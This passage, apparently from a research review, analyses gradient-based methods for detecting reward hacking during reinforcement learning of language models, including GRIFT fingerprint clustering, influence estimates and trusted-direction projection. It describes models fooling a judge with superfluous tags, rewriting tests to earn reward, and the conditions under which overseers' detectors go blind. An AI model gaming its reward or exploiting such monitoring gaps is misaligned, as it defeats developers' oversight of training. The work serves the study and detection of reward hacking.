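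*ARES* (2025) contrasts adding a KL penalty to the loss as a separate term with subtracting it from each rollout's reward. In the second case, the penalty enters the comparison between rollouts, so a group with equal task rewards can have unequal total rewards. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which scales even tiny differences up to advantages of ordinary size. A detector would register a normal-looking advantage-weighted gradient even though drift was its only source. Many recent systems omit the KL penalty, and their zero-variance groups contribute nothing to the gradient.

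The optimiser can move the parameters even when an entire batch has zero gradient. *ANCORA* (2026) analyses this for AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. Under the usual settings, AdamW's momentum is multiplied by 0.9 at each zero-gradient step, so earlier gradients keep moving the parameters for a while. Its running estimate of gradient size shrinks more slowly. The remaining movement adds up to about nine or ten ordinary steps, and weight decay, which pulls all parameters slightly towards zero, continues indefinitely.

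This affects methods based on parameter changes more than methods that compute a gradient for each rollout. An overseer who compared the model before and after a zero-gradient batch could attribute to that batch a change earlier batches caused. The near-zero cosine similarity that Mukherjee and colleagues found suggests that the leftover movement needn't resemble anything the current rollouts would have produced. Developers can prevent this confusion by turning momentum off, as *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes for that model's weight matrices during reinforcement learning. Each update to those matrices then depends only on the current batch of rollouts.

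### Clipping removes the surprising tokens

Clipping can set a token's gradient to zero even when its advantage is large. Training systems often reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates, during which the policy moves away from the version that sampled them. For each token, GRPO tracks the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability at sampling. With a typical limit of 0.2, the reward gradient disappears in two cases:

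- the advantage is positive and ρ has risen above 1.2
- the advantage is negative and ρ has fallen below 0.8

On the first update, ρ is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect. After that, clipping mainly affects unlikely tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives that the variance of ρ grows roughly as (1 − π)², and a fit to training data gave an exponent of 1.90, close to the predicted 2. If a token's probability starts above 0.83, its ρ can never exceed the upper limit, because the probability can't rise above 1.

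Clipping tends to remove low-probability tokens from the gradient, even though they supply most of it when the policy is confident. In GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B on maths, low-probability tokens had much larger gradients than high-probability ones when the policy stayed close to the version that sampled the rollouts. As the policy moved away from that version, clipping suppressed the low-probability tokens and high-probability ones dominated the gradient.

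This loss can occur with little change in the gradient's length. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* compares clipped gradients with gradients from a single update on the same samples, and finds similar magnitudes but an angle of about 47 degrees. That figure is an average across layers of the angle between the main directions of their gradient matrices, not the angle between two single vectors. An overseer can avoid this loss by computing each rollout's gradient before the first update.

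In the same experiments, gradients from rollouts with negative advantages aligned better with the final update than those from rollouts with positive advantages. If this also holds late in training, when most rollouts pass, the direction of the update may reveal more about the remaining failures than about the hacks that earn reward.

### Gradient norm and reward accuracy

A change in the gradient's size can itself be useful. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward model. A stronger reward model stood in for the true preferences. At regular intervals, they reset the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked while the reward rose quickly, then fell once the reward levelled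 off.

As the gradient shrank, the solution's sharpness, estimated as the largest drop in expected reward among 32 random perturbations of the parameters, also fell. The learned reward model's error on the policy's current summaries fell too, so the gradient's decline in this run wasn't simply a loss of useful signal.

In another experiment, the gradient norm rose when hacking began. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered GSM8K questions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged the answers. The smaller model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and new HTML tags, and its true accuracy collapsed. Adding a penalty on the gradient norm raised final test accuracy to 41.0%, compared with 20.7% without any penalty and 24.2% with a KL penalty. The improvement suggests that large gradients and hacking are linked by more than timing, at least for this judge.

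The norm describes a whole batch, so as a detector it can't identify which rollouts are hacks. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that monitoring it would be misleading if a policy settled on a flat but incorrect maximum, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward. They did not observe this in their experiments and know of no reward that behaves this way.

In Countdown-Code, the reward may stop varying even though the policy solves no puzzles. Once a rollout has rewritten the test, changes to its arithmetic no longer affect the reward. If a policy and its neighbours in parameter space all rewrite the test every time, the reward is flat around that policy.

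## Gradient similarity and gradient fingerprints

When every rollout on a prompt earns the same reward, an overseer can still compute each rollout's likelihood gradient and compare the directions. On a single prompt, there is a mathematical reason to expect hacks and honest solutions to differ. The average trajectory score over everything the policy might write is zero, so if the policy hacks with probability q and otherwise answers correctly, then

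q s_H + (1 − q) s_C = 0

where s_H and s_C are the average trajectory scores of hacks and correct responses. The two averages must point in exactly opposite directions, unless both are zero. Rewards and advantages play no part in this.

The averages differ in length, though. The hacks' average is (1 − q)/q times as long as the correct responses' average, s_C, which is 60% when q is 5/8 but only 9% when q is 0.92. Late in training, the hacks' average would be close to zero, while the average for the rare correct responses could stay large. The distance between the averages equals the length of s_C divided by q, so it needn't shrink to zero. But individual rollouts also vary in wording, and the resulting variation in their gradients may be much larger than that distance.

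*BPPO* (2026), which proposes a more efficient form of GRPO, made a similar measurement for correct and incorrect responses, but not for hacks. It sampled 16 responses per GSM8K prompt from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and kept only the largest entries of each gradient. Gradients were much more similar between two correct responses to the same prompt, or two incorrect ones, than between responses to different prompts. For pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, the similarity was low and negative. The zero-average rule predicts this pattern for likelihood gradients. Multiplying by advantages would reverse the gradients of incorrect responses and make these mixed pairs similar on average, so the measured gradients probably did not include advantages.

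### How GRIFT builds a fingerprint

GRIFT, the detector from Wang and colleagues, has to sort responses to many different prompts at once. It works in six steps.

1. It measures how similar each layer's activations are to those of the layer before, averaged over tokens and responses, and selects the five layers where they change most.
2. It attaches adapters, small add-on matrices of rank 32, to the attention matrices, and computes the gradient of the response's language-modelling loss with respect to the adapter parameters in the selected layers.
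3. It multiplies this gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers, and scales the result to length 1.
4. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest each cluster's centre and labels them as hacks, non-hacks or unclear. Nobody tells it what the loophole is. The cluster with the larger share of non-hacks becomes the honest one.
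6. Each response gets a score between 0 and 1 that rises as its fingerprint gets closer to the hacking centre than to the honest one.

The score is

S = exp(−d_H) / (exp(−d_H) + exp(−d_C))

where d_H and d_C are the squared distances to the hacking and honest centres. It depends only on the difference d_C − d_H, which changes linearly along the line joining the two centres. A response's score therefore reflects its position along that one line, and the fingerprint's variation in every other direction has no effect.

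No step in GRIFT uses a reward or an advantage, so premise 2 is false for it. Given the same model, clusters and labels, a response gets the same score whether the other rollouts in its group all passed or all failed.

The compression loses little, since a random projection to 1,024 dimensions typically changes the cosine similarity of two vectors by about 0.03. The choice of layers matters more. On logic puzzles, using only the selected layers raised the detection score at step 10 from 79 to 83 out of 100 and cut the reported running time from 10.2 minutes per sample to 2.8. Full gradients without adapters took 120 minutes.

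### Three kinds of reward hack

Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on maths, code and logic puzzles. The maths prompts contain the disguised problem number from the earlier example, and the coding prompts, from the APPS collection, contain a similar planted hint. For both, a response counts as a hack if it is correct with the true hint but wrong with a false one. The logic puzzles come from AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test. Their prompts don't reveal the answer, but a model can earn reward by guessing. The labels for these puzzles depend on GPT-5's assessment of whether the reasoning supported the answer.

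The experiments compared GRIFT with two other detectors. CoT-Monitor uses a Qwen2.5 model with 32 or 72 billion parameters to read the reasoning and decide whether it is a hack. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at several points and forces the model that wrote it to answer, since a model that already has the answer can give it without the rest of its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged responses that belong to the class) with recall (the share of the class that the detector flags). On logic puzzles, GRIFT scored around 0.80, TRACE about 0.60 and CoT-Monitor about 0.40. On code, GRIFT and TRACE again scored around 0.80 and 0.60, but CoT-Monitor scored around 0.10. On maths, GRIFT started at 0.77, while TRACE and CoT-Monitor reached at most 0.53 and 0.43 in the early steps.

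These gaps are large, but GRIFT used 32 responses labelled by a stronger model, GPT-5.3, while the other detectors used no labelled examples.

### The late drop on maths

GRIFT's lead on maths disappeared within 20 training steps, by which time the hack rate had reached 92%. Wang and colleagues also clustered the policy's hidden activations and ordinary text embeddings for the same responses, and trained a linear classifier on labelled activations. The F1 scores were as follows.

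| Step | GRIFT | Activations, clustered | Text embeddings, clustered | Activations, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

All three clustering methods collapsed at the same step. One of them clusters text embeddings, which involve no gradients, so vanishing advantages and short trajectory scores can't explain its failure. Class imbalance, which Wang and colleagues blame for GRIFT's drop, could explain all three collapses.

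Part of the drop comes from the F1 score itself. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives a formula for F1 at any class share, which simplifies to

F1 = 2aφ / (φ + aφ + (1 − b)(1 − φ))

Here φ is the share of responses in the positive class (the one the detector is meant to find), a is the fraction of that class it labels correctly, and b is the fraction of the other class it labels correctly. Changing φ alone greatly changes the score.

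| Detector | F1 at φ = 0.5 | F1 at φ = 0.08 | F1 at φ = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 80% of each class correctly | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Puts every response in the positive class | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.96 |

Wang and colleagues don't say which class they treat as positive, but the maths scores make sense only if it is the honest one. If it were the hacks, an F1 of 0.16 would mean that GRIFT missed at least nine hacks in ten. That would be far worse than guessing, since hacks made up 92% of responses at step 20. With honest responses as the positive class, guessing scores about 0.14, close to all three clustering results.

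On this reading, the score of a detector that stayed 80% accurate on both classes would still have fallen from 0.80 on an even mix to 0.39 at step 20. The change in class shares alone therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of a drop of this size. The rest of the drop, from 0.39 to about 0.16, means that the clusters no longer matched the behaviours.

The same effect may have inflated the early scores. Wang and colleagues used 261 honest responses and 109 hacks in a separate comparison of surface features on maths at step 5. If the detection test had the same mix, labelling every response honest would have scored 0.83, which is higher than GRIFT's score.

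### Why K-means splits the majority

*Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) describes a "uniform effect", in which K-means produces clusters of similar size even when the true groups differ greatly in size. A short calculation shows why. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. Suppose that a share φ of N responses is honest and that the average fingerprints of honest responses and hacks are a distance D apart. Splitting by behaviour reduces the total by

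N φ(1 − φ) D²

Now suppose that the fingerprints also vary in some unrelated way, such as by maths topic, with a bell-shaped distribution and standard deviation σ. Splitting down the middle of that variation reduces the total by about 0.64 N σ², whatever the hack rate. The split by behaviour wins only if

D > 0.8 σ / √(φ(1 − φ))

For K-means to find the hacks, D must exceed 1.6σ with an even mix and 2.9σ when 8% of responses are honest. K-means can therefore stop finding them even if no fingerprint has changed, so such a failure doesn't support premise 4.

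Imbalance late in training isn't unusual. In a GRPO experiment by Moya and colleagues, the hacked share of accepted responses rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, and from a different starting checkpoint it rose from 61.2% to 99.5%. At 97.8%, only 2.2% of accepted responses are honest, so D would have to exceed 5.4σ. Even a detector that was 80% accurate on both classes would have an F1 of only 0.15 on the honest responses.

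Other clustering algorithms might work better, but Wang and colleagues compared them on maths only at step 10, before the collapse. A Gaussian mixture, which can fit groups of unequal size, scored 0.758 at that step, against 0.750 for K-means.

Some evidence suggests that the maths fingerprints still contained information at step 20. When Wang and colleagues checked the clusters by changing the hints, 47% of responses in the honest cluster were truly honest, compared with 4.5% in the other cluster. If 8% of all responses were honest, clusters with these proportions would give an F1 of about 0.48, not 0.16. The two results therefore can't describe the same split of the same sample, and it is unclear why they differ.

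The linear classifier's steady scores are also hard to interpret. If its F1 uses honest responses as the positive class, 0.52 at step 20 is far better than guessing, so the activations clearly still separated the behaviours. If its F1 is averaged over both classes, labelling every response a hack would score 0.48, so the classifier may have learned almost nothing.

Class imbalance is therefore the best explanation of the drop, but the gradients may also have lost some information. When every clustering method scores close to chance, a further loss specific to gradients wouldn't show in the scores. GRIFT did fall further than the activation clusters, though partly because it started higher.

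An overseer could separate the two explanations by testing GRIFT at step 20 on equal numbers of hacks and honest responses, or by reporting its true-positive and false-positive rates. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that these rates don't depend on the class shares, whereas precision does. If the clustering has failed, only the balanced sample would show what the fingerprints still contain. No published study appears to have done this, or to have followed a gradient-comparing detector until training converged.

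### Code and logic puzzles

The coding runs were much longer but showed no comparable decline. Wang and colleagues checked the clusters at five points between steps 75 and 375. Each time, honest responses made up 55% to 59% of the honest cluster and 9% to 10% of the hacking cluster. The hack rate had reached 81% by step 300, so GRIFT still separated the behaviours when most responses were hacks. These results fit the imbalance explanation better than a steady decay with training time, although 81% is well below the extreme hack rate reached on maths.

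The language model that labelled the clusters was less reliable than the clustering. On code, it rated 94% to 100% of the central responses in the honest cluster as non-hacks. The labelling still worked because the model only had to rank the two clusters correctly, but an overseer shouldn't use the model's percentages to estimate the hack rate.

On logic puzzles, GRIFT's F1 fell from 0.83 at steps 5 and 10 to 0.77 at step 25. Two-dimensional plots of the fingerprints had roughly two clusters at step 10 and three at step 25. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to K-means forcing three groups into two. Such plots can exaggerate clusters, but if the third is real, the fingerprints became more structured as training went on. A detector with a fixed number of clusters would then perform worse even if the signal had not weakened.

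Gradient norms showed no general decline early in training either, since three of the four group averages rose between steps 5 and 10. On maths, the mean norm went from 0.23 to 0.27 for hacks and from 0.24 to 0.22 for honest responses. On logic puzzles, it rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for hacks and from 0.25 to 0.31 for honest responses. The spread within each group was much larger than these changes, so the norm wouldn't have identified the hacks. Both steps came before the late drop, and we can't infer anything about the gradients at step 20 from these norms.

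### Whether late detection matters

Wang and colleagues reply that detection is less useful once hacking dominates, because developers need to intervene earlier. They have a point, since at a 92% hack rate, a developer who tested 16 random responses with false hints would find about 15 hacks on average, and wouldn't need a fingerprint to learn that training had gone wrong.

However, that test requires knowing where the loophole is. Someone who receives a finished model may not know, and may want to find the few honest responses or learn what the hacks have in common. The same imbalance can also weaken early detection. The factor φ(1 − φ) is the same when 8% of responses are hacks as when 8% are honest, so K-means could miss a hack when it first appears, which is when a warning would be most valuable. GRIFT's good early results come from checkpoints where hacks were already fairly common.

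GRIFT helped when Wang and colleagues intervened early. They stopped training at step 10 on maths and step 20 on code, before hacking had taken over, and sampled new responses to the training problems. They discarded wrong answers, used a detector to remove likely hacks, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. True accuracy was as follows.

| | Maths | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
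| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on responses TRACE selected | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on responses GRIFT selected | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

The logic puzzle figures are ordinary test accuracy, since those prompts contain no hints to change. Training on prompts without the loophole reached 48.4% on maths and 36.5% on code, so filtering recovered only part of the loss. On maths, 88% of the responses that GRIFT kept passed the false-hint test, compared with 71% for TRACE. The results show that fingerprints can be useful while honest responses are still common, but not whether filtering would work from a checkpoint where honest responses are rare.

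### Projecting updates onto a trusted direction

With clustering, what counts as a hack depends on the current batch of responses. An overseer can instead compare gradients with a reference chosen in advance, which avoids the imbalance problem but creates another problem if the reference goes out of date.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use such a reference to limit what training can change. They build on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), which analyses how much of the reasoning gain comes from the single leading direction of each weight matrix's change during reinforcement learning. Their method first trains the model briefly on clean supervised data and finds the K leading output directions of the resulting parameter change. During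 reinforcement learning, it replaces the gradient G of each weight matrix with

U Λ Uᵀ G

where the columns of U are the K trusted directions and Λ is a diagonal matrix that gives more weight to the stronger ones. The projection discards everything in G outside those directions.

G is the gradient of the whole training objective, so it includes the advantages, and premise 2 holds. If every group in a batch has zero variance, only the KL penalty's gradient is left to project. This doesn't weaken the method as it would a detector, because the model can't learn a new hack from a vanishing gradient. However, the projection can't identify which rollouts are hacks or remove a hack the model has already learned.

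Deng and colleagues tested it on the same kind of maths loophole as GRIFT, also with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With ordinary training, the model reached a reward near 0.9 by hacking within about 50 steps. With K = 1, it didn't reach that level in 400 steps. With K = 5 or 10, it stayed free of hacking for 200 steps.

True reward, measured without the loophole, shows the benefit more directly. After two passes through the data, it was between 0.51 and 0.53 with the projection, but had fallen to zero under both ordinary training and gradient regularisation, the norm penalty that Ackermann and colleagues found helpful in other settings. However, the published batch settings imply that two passes took about 190 steps, if those settings count individual rollouts. The comparison would then end just before the 200-step limit for K = 5 and K = 10, and leave out the period when those versions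 may have started to hack.

The trusted directions come from the initial warm-up and stay fixed. Deng and colleagues measured how much directions change during training by comparing the leading direction of the parameter change at step 20 with that at step 80. In a clean run, the cosine similarity averaged around 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. In a hacking run, it was roughly 0.2 lower on average and fell below 0.1 in the worst layers of some modules. Even clean training moves away from its early direction, and the figures may understate this change because both parameter changes include the first 20 steps.

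Outdated trusted directions could block useful learning as well as hacks. Deng and colleagues report early positive results from updating the directions during training, but leave a full study to future work. If an overseer took new directions from reinforcement learning after hacking had begun, it could end up trusting the hack's direction.

The drift itself could serve as a warning sign. The argument from vanishing advantages doesn't apply to it, because it depends on accumulated parameter changes, which remain after the gradients vanish. However, it describes a whole run rather than individual rollouts, and an overseer needs a clean run for comparison.

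Not all references go out of date this quickly. *From Rebound to Remedy* extracted three concept directions from a model's activations before reinforcement learning, after ordinary training, and after training with access to a hack. The directions from both trained models had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the originals. These directions describe how the model represents a concept, not how training changes its parameters, so a reference built from activations could stay accurate much longer than one built from parameter updates.

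### Comparing each response with an expert solution

Gradient-Aligned Reward, from *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), recomputes its reference as the policy changes. It is meant to reward better reasoning among correct answers, not to catch hacks, but it also has to distinguish between responses with equal rewards.

For each correct response, the method computes the gradient of the language-modelling loss with respect to the activations that enter the model's final layer. It multiplies each entry of that gradient by the matching activation, averages over the response's tokens and scales the result to length 1. It does the same for an expert's written solution to the problem, then takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A response earns a bonus on top of the usual reward if its similarity is above its group's average.

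The gradient in this comparison has no advantage term, so premise 2 is false here too. GRPO computes advantages only afterwards, from the modified rewards. When every answer in a group is correct, the bonus can make the rewards unequal, which restores a training signal.

The expert's text never changes, but the method recomputes its gradient with the current policy for every batch of rollouts. This keeps the reference vector from becoming outdated, as a fixed trusted direction can. As the policy grows confident, the expert gradient may also shrink less than the gradients of the policy's own responses, because an expert solution can contain tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, and those produce large gradients.

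Zheng and colleagues also show that the inner product of two texts' gradients with respect to the final layer's weights is approximately the product of two factors. One compares the texts' average prediction errors, and the other compares their average activations. Only the errors shrink as the policy becomes confident. The approximation is good when prediction errors vary little from token to token, which is a strong assumption for long texts.

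During 400 steps of training Qwen3-8B, the mean similarity of correct responses to the expert solutions rose from 0.10 to 0.42, as expected, since training rewarded it. The spread also narrowed, which matters more for oversight because correct responses became harder to rank by this measure, even though the measure does not include the advantage. The reasoning in these responses may have become more alike, or the policy may have learned whatever raises the similarity score.

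Zheng and colleagues sorted correct responses to six problems by solution method. Those using the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for those using a different valid method. An overseer who treated low similarity as a sign of hacking would therefore also flag honest solutions that used an unusual method. The researchers didn't test whether hacks score lower than honest solutions.

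## Influence estimates in online reinforcement learning

Influence estimates describe how training on a response changed the model, so their calculation includes rewards by design. This makes them the most likely of the three families of signal to fade as training converges.

### The first-order formula

Suppose the optimiser takes one plain gradient step on a single sample z. With learning rate η and training loss ℓ, the parameters change by −η∇ℓ(z). Let f be a quantity that an overseer cares about and can differentiate, such as the log-probability of a particular response. To first order, the step changes f by

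−η ∇f · ∇ℓ(z)

This is the sample's influence on f. "First order" means that the formula treats f as a straight line over the length of the step, which is reasonable for small steps. For a rollout with advantage A and trajectory score ψ, the loss gradient is −Aψ, so the influence is

η A (∇f · ψ)

If f is the log-probability of another response, ∇f is that response's trajectory score. A positive influence then means that training on the rollout made the other response more likely.

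Most of this work builds on TracIn, which adds up these inner products over every step that used the sample. TracIn assumes a fixed dataset, but in online reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data, so each update changes which rollouts later updates will use. An early hack might have more influence by making later hacks likely than through its own update. Hu and colleagues point out that TracIn misses this effect and that the errors may compound from round to round. The effect is also hard to account for because gradients can't pass directly through random sampling.

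### Influence within one round

Hu and colleagues calculate influence only within one round of PPO, in which the current policy fills a buffer with data and the optimiser then makes several passes over it. TracIn applies because the data stay fixed during those passes. In a control task, each record in the buffer is one action in one state, with its reward and estimated advantage. For a language model, each record is a prompt and a whole response.

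The influence estimates use two targets. The first is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state. The second, a proxy for expected return, is the average of log π(a | s) times the advantage over states s and actions a produced by a reference policy. That policy is the one that filled the buffer, so the same records are both the training data and the standard for judging it.

This limits what an overseer can learn from the return score. At the start of a round, the return target's gradient is essentially the buffer's average update, so a record scores well if its gradient points in the same direction as that average. If hacks dominate the average, they will tend to score well too. A negative score would then mark a rollout whose gradient opposes the average, which could easily be an honest one.

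The scores served their original purpose of speeding up learning. In a small grid game, the records with the most negative scores tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign. Hu and colleagues built a filtering algorithm, IIF, that discards some of the negative records, trains on the rest and then collects new data. Across six navigation and control tasks, it matched standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Discarding records at random did worse than standard training.

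Discarding every negative record often helped less than discarding only some. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, removing an eighth of the negative records saved 28% of the rounds on average, but removing all of them saved only 9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the influence of a group of records isn't simply the sum of their individual influences.

They also trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. IIF discarded about half of the responses, cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds, and needed about a third as many rounds to match standard PPO. None of these experiments tested whether the scores can find cheating. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) comes closer. It computes an influence score for each response in PPO training and uses the scores to filter out correct answers with potentially spurious reasoning.

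### Comparing prompts with a validation set

Several related methods score whole training examples or prompts to decide what the model should train on. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose RFT-Inf in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*. It measures an example's importance by how much removing it would change the final training reward, and estimates this change with a first-order approximation, without retraining the model. The gradient of expected reward is a policy gradient, so rewards affect the estimate through the target as well as through the example's own update.

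*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROPI, which compares the policy gradient of each training prompt with the average policy gradient on a validation set. Generating new responses to every candidate prompt would take too long. In one setup, generating a batch took 320 seconds, while a forward and backward pass took 36. CROPI therefore samples responses from the initial model once and reuses them throughout training. It computes gradients from the current policy but keeps the advantages from the initial model.

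A prompt that the policy has since mastered can therefore keep a nonzero influence score. However, the advantages are based on the initial model's performance, not the current model's, so a prompt that the initial model always solved or always failed has a zero gradient throughout training. Zhu and colleagues checked the approximation at step 200 and found a cosine similarity above 0.6 between reused-response and fresh-response gradients for 40 of 50 prompts. But they chose only prompts on which both the initial and the current model had mixed results, which excludes every prompt whose advantages had vanished.

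In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) instead sample new responses to both candidate and validation problems in every selection round. They rank the candidates by the cosine similarity of their policy gradients to the average validation gradient, so both gradients use current advantages. They prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate strictly between 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes the length of a problem's expected gradient but not its direction.

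*GradAlign* needs a backward pass for every sampled response. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only the gradient of the model's output layer. For each token, that gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the activations entering the layer, and a forward pass provides both. In reinforcement learning, each token's gradient is also multiplied by a weight that includes the advantage.

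This substitution cut the computation needed for scoring by a factor of 3.0. When half of the candidate problems had random rewards, those problems made up 29.7% of the ones LESSER selected, compared with 27.3% of the ones selected using full gradients. LESSER avoids backpropagation but still depends on reward, so a group with zero reward variance still gives a zero vector.

### Shrinking on both sides

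*Behavior Injection* (2025) derives how one GRPO step on a prompt changes performance on another. The result includes a factor of √(p(1 − p)), the reward's standard deviation, where p is the training prompt's success rate. If the target gradient is also a GRPO policy gradient, computed on prompts with the same success rate, it contributes the same factor, so its inner product with the training gradient scales with p(1 − p). Other things equal, this inner product falls about 25-fold when p rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

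The size of the fall depends on the method:

| Training update | Target | Fall from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Log-probability of a fixed response | 5-fold |
| GRPO | GRPO policy gradient | 25-fold |
| Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO policy gradient | 640-fold |

The signal weakens most under Dr. GRPO because each prompt's update scales with the variance of the rewards rather than their standard deviation. All three figures leave out changes in the trajectory scores. The gradient of a fixed response's log-probability contains no advantage term, but it still shrinks as the policy becomes more confident in the response. But a validation set that stays difficult keeps the target's gradient large after the policy has mastered the training prompts.

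Cosine similarity removes these factors whenever neither gradient is zero, but it can't remove noise. When Zhu and colleagues compressed complete gradients with a random projection, the similarity ranking was barely better than chance. Randomly discarding 90% of the gradient's entries before projecting raised the ranking's precision from about 13% to nearly 80%. They suspect that the projection amplified rounding errors from 16-bit arithmetic. If so, the problem could get worse as the true gradients shrink.

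### How scores and gains change during training

Hu and colleagues observed the fading directly, although in small networks. In a highway driving simulation, they traced how the policy learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those that paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one. Later, the top records came from similar traffic situations. Near convergence, most scores settled close to zero and noise dominated them. The same three phases appeared in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm.

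This supports the claim that the signal shrinks, but less clearly shows that the information disappeared. Hu and colleagues also divided each round's scores by the largest one and measured whether similar records had similar scores. At the end, similar records mostly still had similar scores, with small fluctuations. This isn't decisive, because the measure would give the same result if one outlier were far larger than all the other scores.

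For language models, the best evidence comes from the problems that GradAlign selected at different times. In one of two experiments, half of the training problems were rewarded by coin flip, so a good selector should avoid them. In the other, the target task was Countdown number puzzles, which made up 11.8% of the training pool.

| | Step 0 | Later in training | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
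| Selected problems with coin-flip rewards (lower is better) | 17.8% | 29.9% (step 100) | 50.0% |
| Selected problems from Countdown (higher is better) | 92.9% | 62.1% (step 50) | 11.8% |

Selection got worse in both experiments but remained much better than chance. Vanishing advantages could explain part of the decline. Advantages vanish on a genuine problem as the policy masters it, but they persist on a problem with coin-flip rewards because its pass rate always stays near 50%. The policy may also have already learned most of what it could from the Countdown problems, in which case choosing fewer of them would have been sensible. Yang and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

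Zhu and colleagues compared scores calculated once with scores that CROPI recalculated every 200 steps. Average accuracy on the target benchmarks was as follows.

| | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 68.0% | 69.4% |
| Influence scored once, from the initial model | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| Influence rescored every 200 steps | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The one-time scores gave a small early lead that had reversed by step 1,000, which suggests that influence scores go out of date. Rescoring preserved the lead. For equal running time, CROPI's advantage over ordinary GRPO narrowed from 0.9 percentage points after 12 hours to 0.6 after 24. The scores may have become less useful, or both runs may just have been approaching the same ceiling, but differences this small are weak evidence for either explanation.

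### True and misleading zeros

When every rollout on a prompt gets the same reward, the influence estimate is exactly zero. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) selects training problems by projecting policy gradients onto the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable components. A problem whose sampled answers all earn the same reward has a zero representation, so the selection rule never picks it. Some of these problems are too hard for the small model that produced the gradients, but the model in training should eventually learn them. Jing and colleagues therefore manually add back every problem that the small model always failed.

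They leave out the always-solved problems, which makes sense when choosing training data, since the model has little left to learn from them. But these could be the problems on which the policy hacks every time, which an overseer would want to catch. In one of the GRPO experiments by Moya and colleagues in which hacks took over, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses by the end. At that rate, at least 95% of groups of eight would contain only accepted responses. Every rollout in those groups would have zero influence, although nearly all would be hacks.

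Such a zero is correct as a measure of what the rollout taught the model. Without a KL penalty, the rollout contributed nothing to the update, and removing its whole group would leave the sum of the gradients unchanged. The rollout also could not have a delayed effect through that update. *RL-IF* follows a sample's influence through later rounds, but its calculation starts from the sample's own training gradient, so an influence that starts at zero stays at zero.

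An overseer would be wrong to take the zero to mean that the rollout is harmless, or that training didn't produce the behaviour it shows. A policy might learn to rewrite tests from rollouts in its first 200 training steps and still rewrite them in every rollout at step 1,000.

An overseer who only wants to filter the next update can accept influence scores that are truly zero, because a rollout with no gradient can't make the policy worse. Tracing a behaviour's origin requires the earlier rollouts. Neither kind of influence score can identify whether a given response is a hack, which requires a method that examines the response itself.

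### Summing over saved checkpoints

An overseer can look for a behaviour's origin by adding up influence over saved checkpoints. The overseer chooses a hack from late in training as the target, computes its likelihood gradient at each checkpoint, and compares it with the gradients of the rollouts the model was training on at the time. Early rollouts can receive nonzero scores because they had nonzero advantages.

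The target's gradient is also larger at early checkpoints. If a single token determines whether the policy hacks, that token's score vector is about 50 times as long when the policy chooses to hack half the time as at the end of training, when it hacks 99% of the time. The influence estimates for late rollouts are still zero, so the sum can be used to find what taught the behaviour, but not which late rollouts display it.

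Expected return would be a poor target for the overseer's influence estimates. If the overseer evaluated it only at the end of a converged run, the gradient of the return would be close to zero. Every rollout's influence would then be close to zero too, including the rollouts from which the policy learned the hack. *RL-IF* uses the final policy's return as its target, so it would have this weakness at convergence. Its filtering method, RINSE, works in windows of at most five rounds, which keeps the target more current.

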